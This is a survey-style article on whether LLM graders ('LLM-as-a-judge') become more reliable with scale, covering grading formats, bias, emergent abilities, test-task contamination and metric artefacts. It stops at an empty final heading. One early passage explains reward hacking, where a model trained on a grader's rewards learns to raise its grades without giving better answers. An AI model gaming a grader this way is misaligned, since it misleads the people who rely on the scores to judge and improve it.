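# Do LLM graders improve reliably with model scale? Emergent abilities and the measurement of grading skill

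## What LLM graders are, and what scale and emergence mean

An LLM grader is a large language model used to score, rank or check answers from other models, humans or itself. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the use of LLMs as graders its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and tested whether strong models such as GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. Human rating is slow and expensive, and a simple program cannot mark open-ended answers that have no key. Many users now assume that a bigger model makes a better grader. Whether that is true depends largely on what "bigger" and "better" mean.

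### What a grader receives and returns

In pairwise comparison, the grader gets a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, also called pointwise scoring, it gets one answer and returns a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt in which the grader writes out its reasoning and then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In the other common format, the grader checks the answer against a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached.

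Each format has drawbacks. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 20 models make 190 pairings and 100 models make 4,950. Single scores avoid this, but Zheng and colleagues expected them to miss small differences and to drift when the grader changes. A reference answer helps most where the grader is likely to go wrong without one. In a small test with ten mathematics questions, each presented in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when prompted to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference solution. A model that can solve a problem may still grade it incorrectly. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answer it was grading.

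A rubric moves part of the judgement from the grader to whoever wrote the criteria. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with pairwise comparison, since a grader with a rubric awards points for defined levels of performance and doesn't have to decide what quality is. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that scoring a student's solution against a rubric and a reference still requires following the logic, noticing missing steps and deciding how much partial credit a flawed argument deserves.

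The graders discussed so far are prompted graders, general language models that someone asks in words for a verdict and that write the verdict out. To make a preference model, or reward model, developers train a language model on pairs of answers with a recorded preference until it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Given a question and an answer, it outputs only a single number. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call prompted graders "generative" and preference models "discriminative". A preference model of this kind scores each answer separately, so the order of the two answers cannot affect the result, whereas a prompted grader that reads both together may well favour the first. However, a prompted grader can take new criteria in plain language and explain its verdict.

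### Where the verdicts go

LLM graders help determine models' rankings on public leaderboards. Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used index of model ability, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes using a language model to check whether answers to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions, match the key. For a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes a panel of three graders that checks each document against each criterion. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its grader models with better ones, and scores on the index rose slightly, though the ranking stayed largely the same. The update also included a new version of one test, but the company attributed the rise to more robust grading.

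LLM graders also supply training signals. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied the reward by scoring answers against expert-written yes-or-no criteria, about seven for each prompt. The grading for 50 training steps cost about $12, which partly explains the method's appeal. *Rubricon* (2026) reports a similar experiment on health questions, in which a 9-billion-parameter model learned from the verdicts of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The same grader then scored the finished model on new questions. This final scoring used rubrics written by human experts, but if training had exploited any quirks of the grader, they could still have raised the score.

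That risk is called reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to get higher grades without giving better answers. The stakes rise as the models being tested become more capable. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added simulated office projects that span several weeks of work and thousands of files. It grades them with both rubrics and pairwise comparisons. Few people could check many of these judgments by hand.

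### What "reliable" can mean

The word covers at least four properties, and a grader can have one without the others. The simplest is agreement with correct labels, which means the grader picks the right answer. Another is agreement with people, who may prefer a well-written answer that contains a mistake. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and on JudgeBench, whose labels mark objective correctness. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. It matched 84% of the human preferences, excluding ties, but only 66% of the correctness labels.

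Agreement with people also measures grading skill over only a narrow range. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other, so nobody should expect a grader to reach 100% on such labels. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that read only the surface form of the answers. These reproduced 67% of MT-Bench's human votes, so a grader could agree with people fairly often without understanding much of what it reads.

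The third property is consistency, which means giving the same verdict when the question is repeated or the two answers are swapped. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers fifty times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict for that pair. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so this figure combines chance with sensitivity to order. It is also probably higher than it would be for clearly unequal answers, because the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. Studies of order alone usually report the position flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped. A stricter measure, both-order accuracy, counts a pair only if the grader judges it correctly in both orders.

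A grader can be consistent without being correct. One that always chose the first answer, for example, would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found something similar in Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. It scored above 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect, but its choices between the first and second position were 19 percentage points away from an even split, even though it had seen every pair in both orders.

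The last property is that the grader ignores features that should not count, such as length, confident tone or neat formatting. Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias toward such features from ordinary error. Suppose one answer correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other states the opposite and cites an impressive but invented handbook. A grader that lacks the knowledge to compare the numbers makes an error, while one that picks the right answer until the citation is added, and then switches, has a bias. More knowledge should correct the error but may not remove the bias.

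Measured length bias depends heavily on the test. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Norman and colleagues tested newer graders on ordinary, unpadded answers and found almost no correlation between length and verdict. Graders can also miss changes they should detect. Chen and colleagues made small edits that changed the quality being judged and other edits that changed only the style. Graders that scored 0.945 for ignoring the style edits scored only 0.319 for responding to the edits that changed quality, so part of their apparent steadiness was insensitivity.

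### Scale, and why a newer model is a poor test of it

"Scale" may refer to parameters, training data or training computation. Parameters are the numbers in the network that training adjusts; a "7B" model has seven billion of them. Data means the number of tokens in the training text. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* at about six per parameter per token. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer must therefore choose between a larger model and more training tokens.

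Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared two models trained with nearly equal computation, roughly 5 and 6 × 10²³ operations by the rule of six. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks, even though it counts as the smaller model if scale means parameters alone.

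The cleanest available test of size compares models on a size ladder, a set of models from one family and generation that differ mainly in number of parameters. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B as a size ladder and treated successive releases by the company MiniMax separately. They don't say what caused any difference between the MiniMax releases, because a new release can change the data, training method and size all at once.

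A newer model can even be smaller in scale than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many tasks, including coding. OpenAI achieved this by putting more work into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes a wider trend in which developers keep getting more ability out of each parameter by improving data, algorithms and architecture.

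Some abilities still depend on model size, even in newer models. Li (2026) notes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a 7B model of 2026 can match a 70B model of 2023 on reasoning tests. But across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found that recall of obscure facts rose with the number of parameters, and newer models showed no detectable gain over older ones of the same size. A small new grader would probably follow an argument as well as a large old one but do worse at checking an unusual fact without a reference. This is hard to test with the leading closed models because their makers do not disclose parameter counts.

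### Scaling laws and emergent abilities

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates scale to loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data, loss falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*:

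$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

Here *N_c* is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The gain is dependable but slow, and on this formula halving the loss would take about nine thousand times as many parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a fuller version that includes the number of training tokens *D*:

$$L(N,D) = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$$

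*E* is the loss that no model can get below, because language is unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite network and from finite training, and they shrink smoothly as *N* and *D* grow, respectively.

These formulas predict loss rather than grading skill. Loss is an average over all the tokens in ordinary text, while a verdict may depend on a single token, "A" or "B". Grading skill could therefore improve steadily, jump or stay the same as loss steadily falls.

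Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, performance stays near chance level, the score that guessing would earn, until scale passes some threshold, and then jumps well above it. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a test of short addition and multiplication problems until it reached 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, identify two features of emergence: sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present at once, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have said beforehand at what model size this would happen. They argue that both usually come from the choice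 of metric.

The threshold for a task can differ between models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Wei and colleagues list the ability as emerging at 280 billion parameters for Gopher but at 70 billion for Chinchilla, with about the same computation. Their list also includes a few tasks that resemble grading. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that Wei and colleagues' 2022 definition is the most used in the academic literature, though some researchers want a stricter one that requires evidence of a new mechanism inside the network. Studies of graders almost always report only scores, so their results bear on the 2022 definition and not the stricter one.

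The following invented figures show what it would look like for a grader to improve steadily, improve suddenly or stay flat with model scale. The grader chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Percentage of pairs judged correctly | 1B | 3B | 10B | 30B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 54 | 60 | 66 | 72 | 78 |
| Sudden | 50 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 78 |
| Flat | 70 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 70 |

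In the steady case, someone who had tested only the four smaller models could have predicted the fifth model's score quite well. In the sudden case, they would have concluded that models of this family cannot grade. The variation between 49 and 51 would not have helped them, because with 400 test pairs chance alone moves a score by two or three points. The flat grader is useful at every size, so paying for a larger one does not improve the grading. Someone who tested only the 1B and 100B models would find a rise of 24 points in the steady case and 28 in the sudden case, and could not tell from the rise which case it was.

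## Whether larger models can grade tasks they were not trained on

People often use LLM graders for tasks they were not trained on, such as applying a new rubric or marking answers from an unusual field. This relies on the broader claim that larger language models cope better with tasks outside their training. If the claim holds, people can describe a grading task in words and a large enough model will do it, much as it will translate or summarise on request, without anyone first collecting thousands of marked answers. A small model would need special training for each kind of grading and might fail when the rubric changed.

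There is good evidence that larger models can grade tasks they were not trained on, but most comparisons don't separate the effect of model size from the effect of practice. Models with different numbers of parameters can also differ in how often they have seen tasks of the same form.

### Few-shot prompting and instruction tuning

OpenAI popularised few-shot prompting with GPT-3 in 2020. As Wei and colleagues describe it in their 2022 survey of emergent abilities, the user puts a few worked examples before the new input, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. A grading prompt might contain three essays with their scores, followed by a fourth essay for the model to score. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for the ability to pick up a task this way.

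On some tasks, only very large models do better than chance. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing is right half the time. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 stayed at chance level even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had suggested.

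Instruction tuning lets a model do new tasks without examples in the prompt. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) created FLAN by further training a Google model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets rewritten as plain instructions. To test it on new tasks, they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis, then trained the model on all but one cluster and tested it on the one left out. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It did much worse on new tasks when the researchers removed the instructions from the training data and kept only the inputs and outputs.

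They then repeated the experiment at five sizes. Tuning substantially improved performance on the missing clusters at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at 8 billion and below. They suggest that learning about 40 tasks may have used up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. Berti and colleagues describe other experiments that fit this explanation, in which a heavy load of memorisation delayed generalisation until the model was much larger or had trained for much longer. If FLAN's threshold were a general rule, tuning could make small graders worse at applying new rubrics, because a new rubric is a new instruction. But the researchers tested nothing between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the benefit arrives suddenly or builds up over that range.

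Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) soon reported a counterexample in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They applied much the same idea to T5, a model with 11 billion parameters. T5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output, whereas GPT-3 and FLAN do both with a single network. The tuned model, T0, is about one sixteenth the size of GPT-3 but matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets from task types missing from T0's tuning data. T0 also beat the untuned 11-billion-parameter model on all 11, so the gain came from the tuning.

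T0 differed from the 8-billion-parameter FLAN in its architecture, its initial training and the variety of its prompts, so the two studies can't show which difference mattered. They do show that a model doesn't need 68 billion parameters to follow new instructions. Small instruction-tuned models are now common, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 that Norman and colleagues tested as a grader. Sanh and colleagues also found that training on more phrasings of each task raised T0's typical score and made it less sensitive to wording. That should matter for grading, because a verdict shouldn't depend on how the request is phrased.

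### The in-context-learning account

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues doubt that large models acquire new abilities at all. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families on 22 tasks and separated the effects of examples in the prompt, instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which depends on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which depends on a sense of how language is formed. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge explain the apparently emergent abilities, and that instruction tuning does not add reasoning.

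*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025), a follow-up by three members of the same group, compared base models given examples in the prompt with instruction-tuned versions of the same models given none. Base models have only learned to predict text. The scores of the two versions rose and fell together across tasks. On six further tasks, three of which earlier work had classed as emergent, the tuned versions solved only what the base models could solve with examples. Tuned models also did best on the tasks in their tuning data, less well on related tasks and worst on unrelated ones.

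The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because hard tasks are hard for both versions, which would produce some correlation whatever the mechanism. The result on the six tasks is better evidence, but it comes from models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that language models in general can only extend patterns in their training data, but experiments on such small models can't support so broad a claim. Berti and colleagues criticize the original study on similar grounds, since models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are much more capable than the ones it tested. These newer models also gain abilities from reinforcement learning, which neither study examined.

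Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that an emergent ability belongs to the whole network and that nobody could derive it from the individual neurons, a point he thinks the debate over in-context learning misses. He may be right, but this definition wouldn't help anyone choose a grader.

If the in-context-learning account is right, a grader of any size will do well where its training data contain similar judgements and badly where they don't. Larger models would still do better, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues think that scale helps a model draw on what it has read. They report one small result that fits this prediction. When they replaced the labels "Premise" and "Hypothesis" in a logic task with "Input 1" and "Input 2", both the base and the tuned models got worse, although the task was the same.

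### What "not trained on" means

In the loosest sense, a task is new to a model if the exact test questions were missing from its training data. The FLAN evaluation used a much stricter rule and excluded every dataset of the same type from instruction tuning. It even excluded paraphrase detection when testing logical inference, because the two are so similar. But the rule didn't cover pretraining, when a model reads a large part of the web. Sanh and colleagues point out that the web contains lists of trivia questions with answers, which serve as training data for question answering. It also contains product reviews, marked essays and forums where readers vote on answers, so a general model has probably had some practice at judging before it is asked to grade.

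In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much such practice matters. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the test when training a model, such as adding question-and-answer text to the training data. They don't regard this as cheating, because the model never sees the test questions.

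They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report practices of this kind, and fitted this formula:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

*A* is accuracy, *C* is training computation and *r* is chance level. Accuracy stays at chance until log *C* reaches *c_e*, the point of emergence, and then rises in a straight line with slope *α*. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones trained with the same computation. The difference was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

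The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training before retesting them. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to half a percentage point on both tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already received similar training.

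To check this explanation, the researchers recreated the gap by giving the extra training to copies of the older models. The copies outscored the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When the researchers trained both groups further on the same data, the gap almost disappeared.

Much of the practice was in the format of the test. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead over older ones when the researchers measured which answer each model found most probable. When the researchers listed the same answers under letters and asked the models to pick one, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

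The point of emergence also moved when the researchers trained the older models on increasing numbers of multiple-choice questions, fitting the formula again each time. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight line in log *C*, with no threshold.

| Practice questions | Training computation at which MMLU scores leave chance level (operations) | Variation explained by a straight line |
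|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from the scale of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to that of a 410-million-parameter model. An ability that had seemed exclusive to large models now improved fairly steadily with scale. Accuracy was the metric throughout. Switching to the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability placed on the right answer, had not removed the jump.

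Extra training can also change how model families compare. Before it, every Pythia model scored at chance on both tests, and Qwen 1.5 looked far better. Afterwards, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 all followed nearly the same trend. This makes another piece of evidence about generalisation harder to interpret. Berti and colleagues describe a study of Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which measured how closely their outputs followed the frequency of phrases in their training text. In larger models, this link was stronger for trivia questions and weaker for translation and GSM8K, which suggests that they remember more facts and also generalise more when the answer isn't in the text. But if no Pythia model could do GSM8K, the weaker link there may only mean that the larger models' wrong answers followed the training text less closely.

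### What this implies for comparing graders

Pairwise comparison is a multiple-choice question with two options, so a small grader that scores at chance may be able to tell a good answer from a bad one but be poor at replying "A" or "B". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test grading, but they note that smaller models have a particularly strong tendency to answer "A", which in a pairwise test would look like a preference for the first answer.

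The problem is more serious now that developers train models specifically to judge. If a 70-billion-parameter grader from one company beats an 8-billion-parameter grader from another, the larger one may have won only because it was trained on more judging data. Comparing different sizes of model from the same family helps, provided that the developer gave them all the same training. A more thorough solution would be to train every grader on the same judgements before comparing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions. This is expensive, and they concede in the 2024 preprint of their paper that it may not work well when a developer has trained on task data that outsiders can't obtain.

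Comparing models after equal training shows how good each could become as a specialist, but someone who changes the rubric every week needs to know how well a model grades without preparation. For that person, a model's practice in judging is a real advantage, as long as it carries over to the new rubric.

### Fine-tuned graders outside their training data

Grading skill often does not transfer to tasks a model was not trained on. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four graders that other researchers had made by fine-tuning open models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on judging data. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned only to choose between pairs of answers, Prometheus had learned only to score single answers, and Auto-J had learned to do both.

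The change of format hurt performance the most. On its own test, Prometheus's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. But when Huang and colleagues asked it to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test, it was right only 25% of the time. When they instead had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, its accuracy rose to 54%. GPT-4 reached 84%, though it had an advantage because it had also supplied the labels for that test.

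The graders that compare pairs of answers transferred better to one another's tests. On PandaLM's test, which has human labels, JudgeLM scored 68%, PandaLM 69%, Auto-J 72% and GPT-4 76%, so PandaLM had no advantage on its own test. The four fine-tuned graders had not seen conversations with several turns in training, and they scored between 49% and 55% on them, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

The fine-tuned graders did worst on LLMBar, a test that includes pairs in which the wrong answer is more fluent or detailed than the right one. On these pairs they were right between 17% and 47% of the time, and GPT-4 between 64% and 77%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the fine-tuned graders must have been choosing wrong answers because of superficial features. Their good results on familiar tests may have depended on the same features.

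Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning had turned these graders into "task-specific classifiers", which had learned to sort one kind of input and could no longer follow general instructions. To test this, they trained three new graders on the same judgements: a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts, the same model with a simple classifier in place of its text output, and DeBERTa, a classifier about 20 times smaller. On JudgeLM's test, all three scored between 81% and 83%. On the data from Prometheus, their scores correlated with each other at 0.95 or above, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. Within the training domain, a model 20 times larger did almost no better, and the graders probably shared many of their mistakes. The main exception was Auto-J's test, where DeBERTa did much worse, possibly because many of the texts were too long for it.

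The fine-tuned graders also tended to ignore new instructions. When Huang and colleagues rewrote Auto-J's prompt to ask about one quality, such as factual accuracy, the model's accuracy changed by less than two points on four of five tests. On the fifth, a safety test, it rose from 72% to 87%. JudgeLM and PandaLM did not reason before giving a verdict even when told to. Few-shot examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%. They didn't reliably help large general models either, raising GPT-3.5 from 64% to 71% on the same test but lowering GPT-4 from 76% to 65%. These results count against the idea that a few marked examples are enough to turn a large model into a good grader.

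Huang and colleagues did not report how the original open models graded before fine-tuning. Because GPT-4 was more general and almost certainly much larger, comparing it with the fine-tuned models can't separate the harm done by narrow training from the weakness of a small model. An experiment that Berti and colleagues describe suggests that narrow training can do harm by itself. When researchers continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 only on text in a new language, within 2,000 training steps it lost nearly all its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. When they mixed in 20% English text, it kept over 94% of that ability. A broader mix of training data might protect a fine-tuned grader in the same way.

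Developers of such graders are more optimistic. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that its grader generalised to judging answers about images, where it did better than GPT-4 given no examples and was 2.5% more precise than GPT-4 given seven. The two findings are compatible, since a grader can work on new subject matter but fail when the format changes or when an answer is designed to look better than it is.

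Huang and colleagues still see a use for small fine-tuned graders. They estimated how confident a fine-tuned grader was in each verdict, compared this with the uncertainty of the model it came from, and sent the half of the cases with the lowest confidence to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's average score across four tests from 70% to 78%, compared with 79% for GPT-4 alone, at half the cost of using GPT-4 for everything. The small grader was evidently good enough on familiar cases, and its confidence helped identify them.

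## How the choice of metric can make steady progress look sudden

Practice with multiple-choice questions moved the point at which MMLU scores rose above chance, so model size alone did not determine that threshold. The scoring method can also produce a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that in many reported cases of emergent abilities, the models improved steadily as they grew and the metric made the improvement look sudden. If they are right, graders that seem useless at one model size and good at the next may have been improving steadily with scale.

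### Exact match over several tokens

The argument starts from the power law that relates loss to the number of parameters *N*, here with a general exponent *a*. Since loss is −log *p*, the probability of a correct token is *p* = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose the right answer is *L* tokens long and the metric is exact match, which gives 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is the product of *L* equal probabilities:

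$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p^{L} = \exp\left(-L\,(N_c/N)^{a}\right)$$

Token edit distance gives partial credit. It counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the right answer, which is about *L*(1 − *p*). The table compares the two metrics for a five-token answer.

| Loss per token | Probability of each correct token | Exact match | Expected edits |
|---|---|---|---|
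| 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Each row adds 0.1 to the probability and removes half an edit. But the first step adds only 5 percentage points to exact match, and the last adds 26. Someone who saw only the smaller models' exact-match scores would probably not expect the largest model to get most answers right.

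Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each token right 30% of the time will produce a perfect five-token answer about once in 400 questions, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Having few large models to test also makes progress look more sudden. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. A gradual rise anywhere in the 26-fold gap between the last two would look like a jump.

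The derivation has two weak points. It assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not really true, though the resulting curves still look much like the published ones. It also requires loss to fall quickly. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, going from the top row of the table to the bottom would take tens of billions of times as many parameters, so loss on the particular task has to fall much faster than average loss. However, Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and their argument requires only that loss fall smoothly.

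### Multiple-choice grades and verdicts

A grader's accuracy can jump while its probabilities change only slightly, because the multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. Multiplying probabilities over a long answer doesn't explain such a jump when the verdict is a single token, as it often is. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.01 to 0.49 leaves the grade at 0, and raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade to 1. Over that second step, the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

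If questions differ in difficulty, they cross the threshold at different model sizes, so the average rises gradually even though the score on each question jumps. The average rises suddenly only if many questions cross at about the same size. This could happen if one factor affects them all equally, such as a grader's preference for the answer shown first. In the invented example below, the smallest grader cannot tell the answers apart and gives the first one a probability of 0.60. Each larger grader shifts another 0.04 of probability towards the better answer.

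| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the better answer when it comes first | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Probability on the better answer when it comes second | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Verdicts correct | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The second and third graders are somewhat sensitive to quality, but not enough to overcome their bias toward the first position. With real pairs the rise would be less abrupt, because some differences in quality are easier to detect than others.

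Verdicts discard useful information in practice. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had models check their own answers to mathematics problems and reply yes or no. They describe the reply as a one-bit version of the probability behind it, so they used the probability to decide which answers a person should review first.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether using the probabilities that are usually discarded makes grading more accurate. In one set-up, a grader scored each answer from 1 to 9. The usual method takes the most probable score, while the alternative averages all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four graders and several formats.

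Averaging also narrowed the apparent gap between the graders. On the MT-Bench pairs where all the human voters agreed, with no reasoning before the score, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.5% to 83.2% and that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 71.9% to 81.5%. The gap fell from about 9 points to 2, but on RewardBench, another set of labelled pairs, it fell only from 12 points to 9. Ties explain part of the narrowing, because a tie earned half a point. Llama's most probable scores tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 17% for GPT-4o, and in Llama's ties its average scores favoured the right answer 69% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama come from different developers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. But it shows that the method used to extract a verdict can make a weaker grader look worse than it is.

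This may matter less for graders that reason before they answer. Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning concentrated the probability on fewer scores, so there was less information for averaging to recover.

### How Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument

The most direct test used GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact-match scoring, performance jumped suddenly with scale when the answer had four or five digits. Performance improved smoothly when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same outputs by token edit distance, so the difference must come from the metric.

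They also kept exact match and generated more test questions. With the larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is stronger support than the change of metric, because it shows improvement on the original measure where earlier tests had shown none.

For other model families, they used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Using a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, they found that only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. Two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so this share can't be explained by nearly every task being scored with those two metrics alone.

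An automatic search for jumps gave a similar result, with at most 5 of the 39 metrics showing emergence. It used an "emergence score", which divides the total range of the scores by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. Berti and colleagues object that this can miss obvious jumps. For example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, below the cut-off. This objection doesn't affect the hand-made list. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn of false positives, since with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some would show a jump by chance.

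They could re-score one of these families, Google's LaMDA, because its outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, its Brier score improved without a jump. Of their results on language models, this one involves the task most like giving a grader's verdict.

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. In another experiment, networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single characters but appeared to jump when they had to get several right in a row. These experiments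 prove that a metric can create a jump, but they can't show that any particular jump in a language model came about that way.

The paper's conclusions are more cautious than its publicity. In Stanford HAI's article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes only that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it acknowledges that language models may still have emergent abilities.

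### Whether the smooth metric is the one that matters

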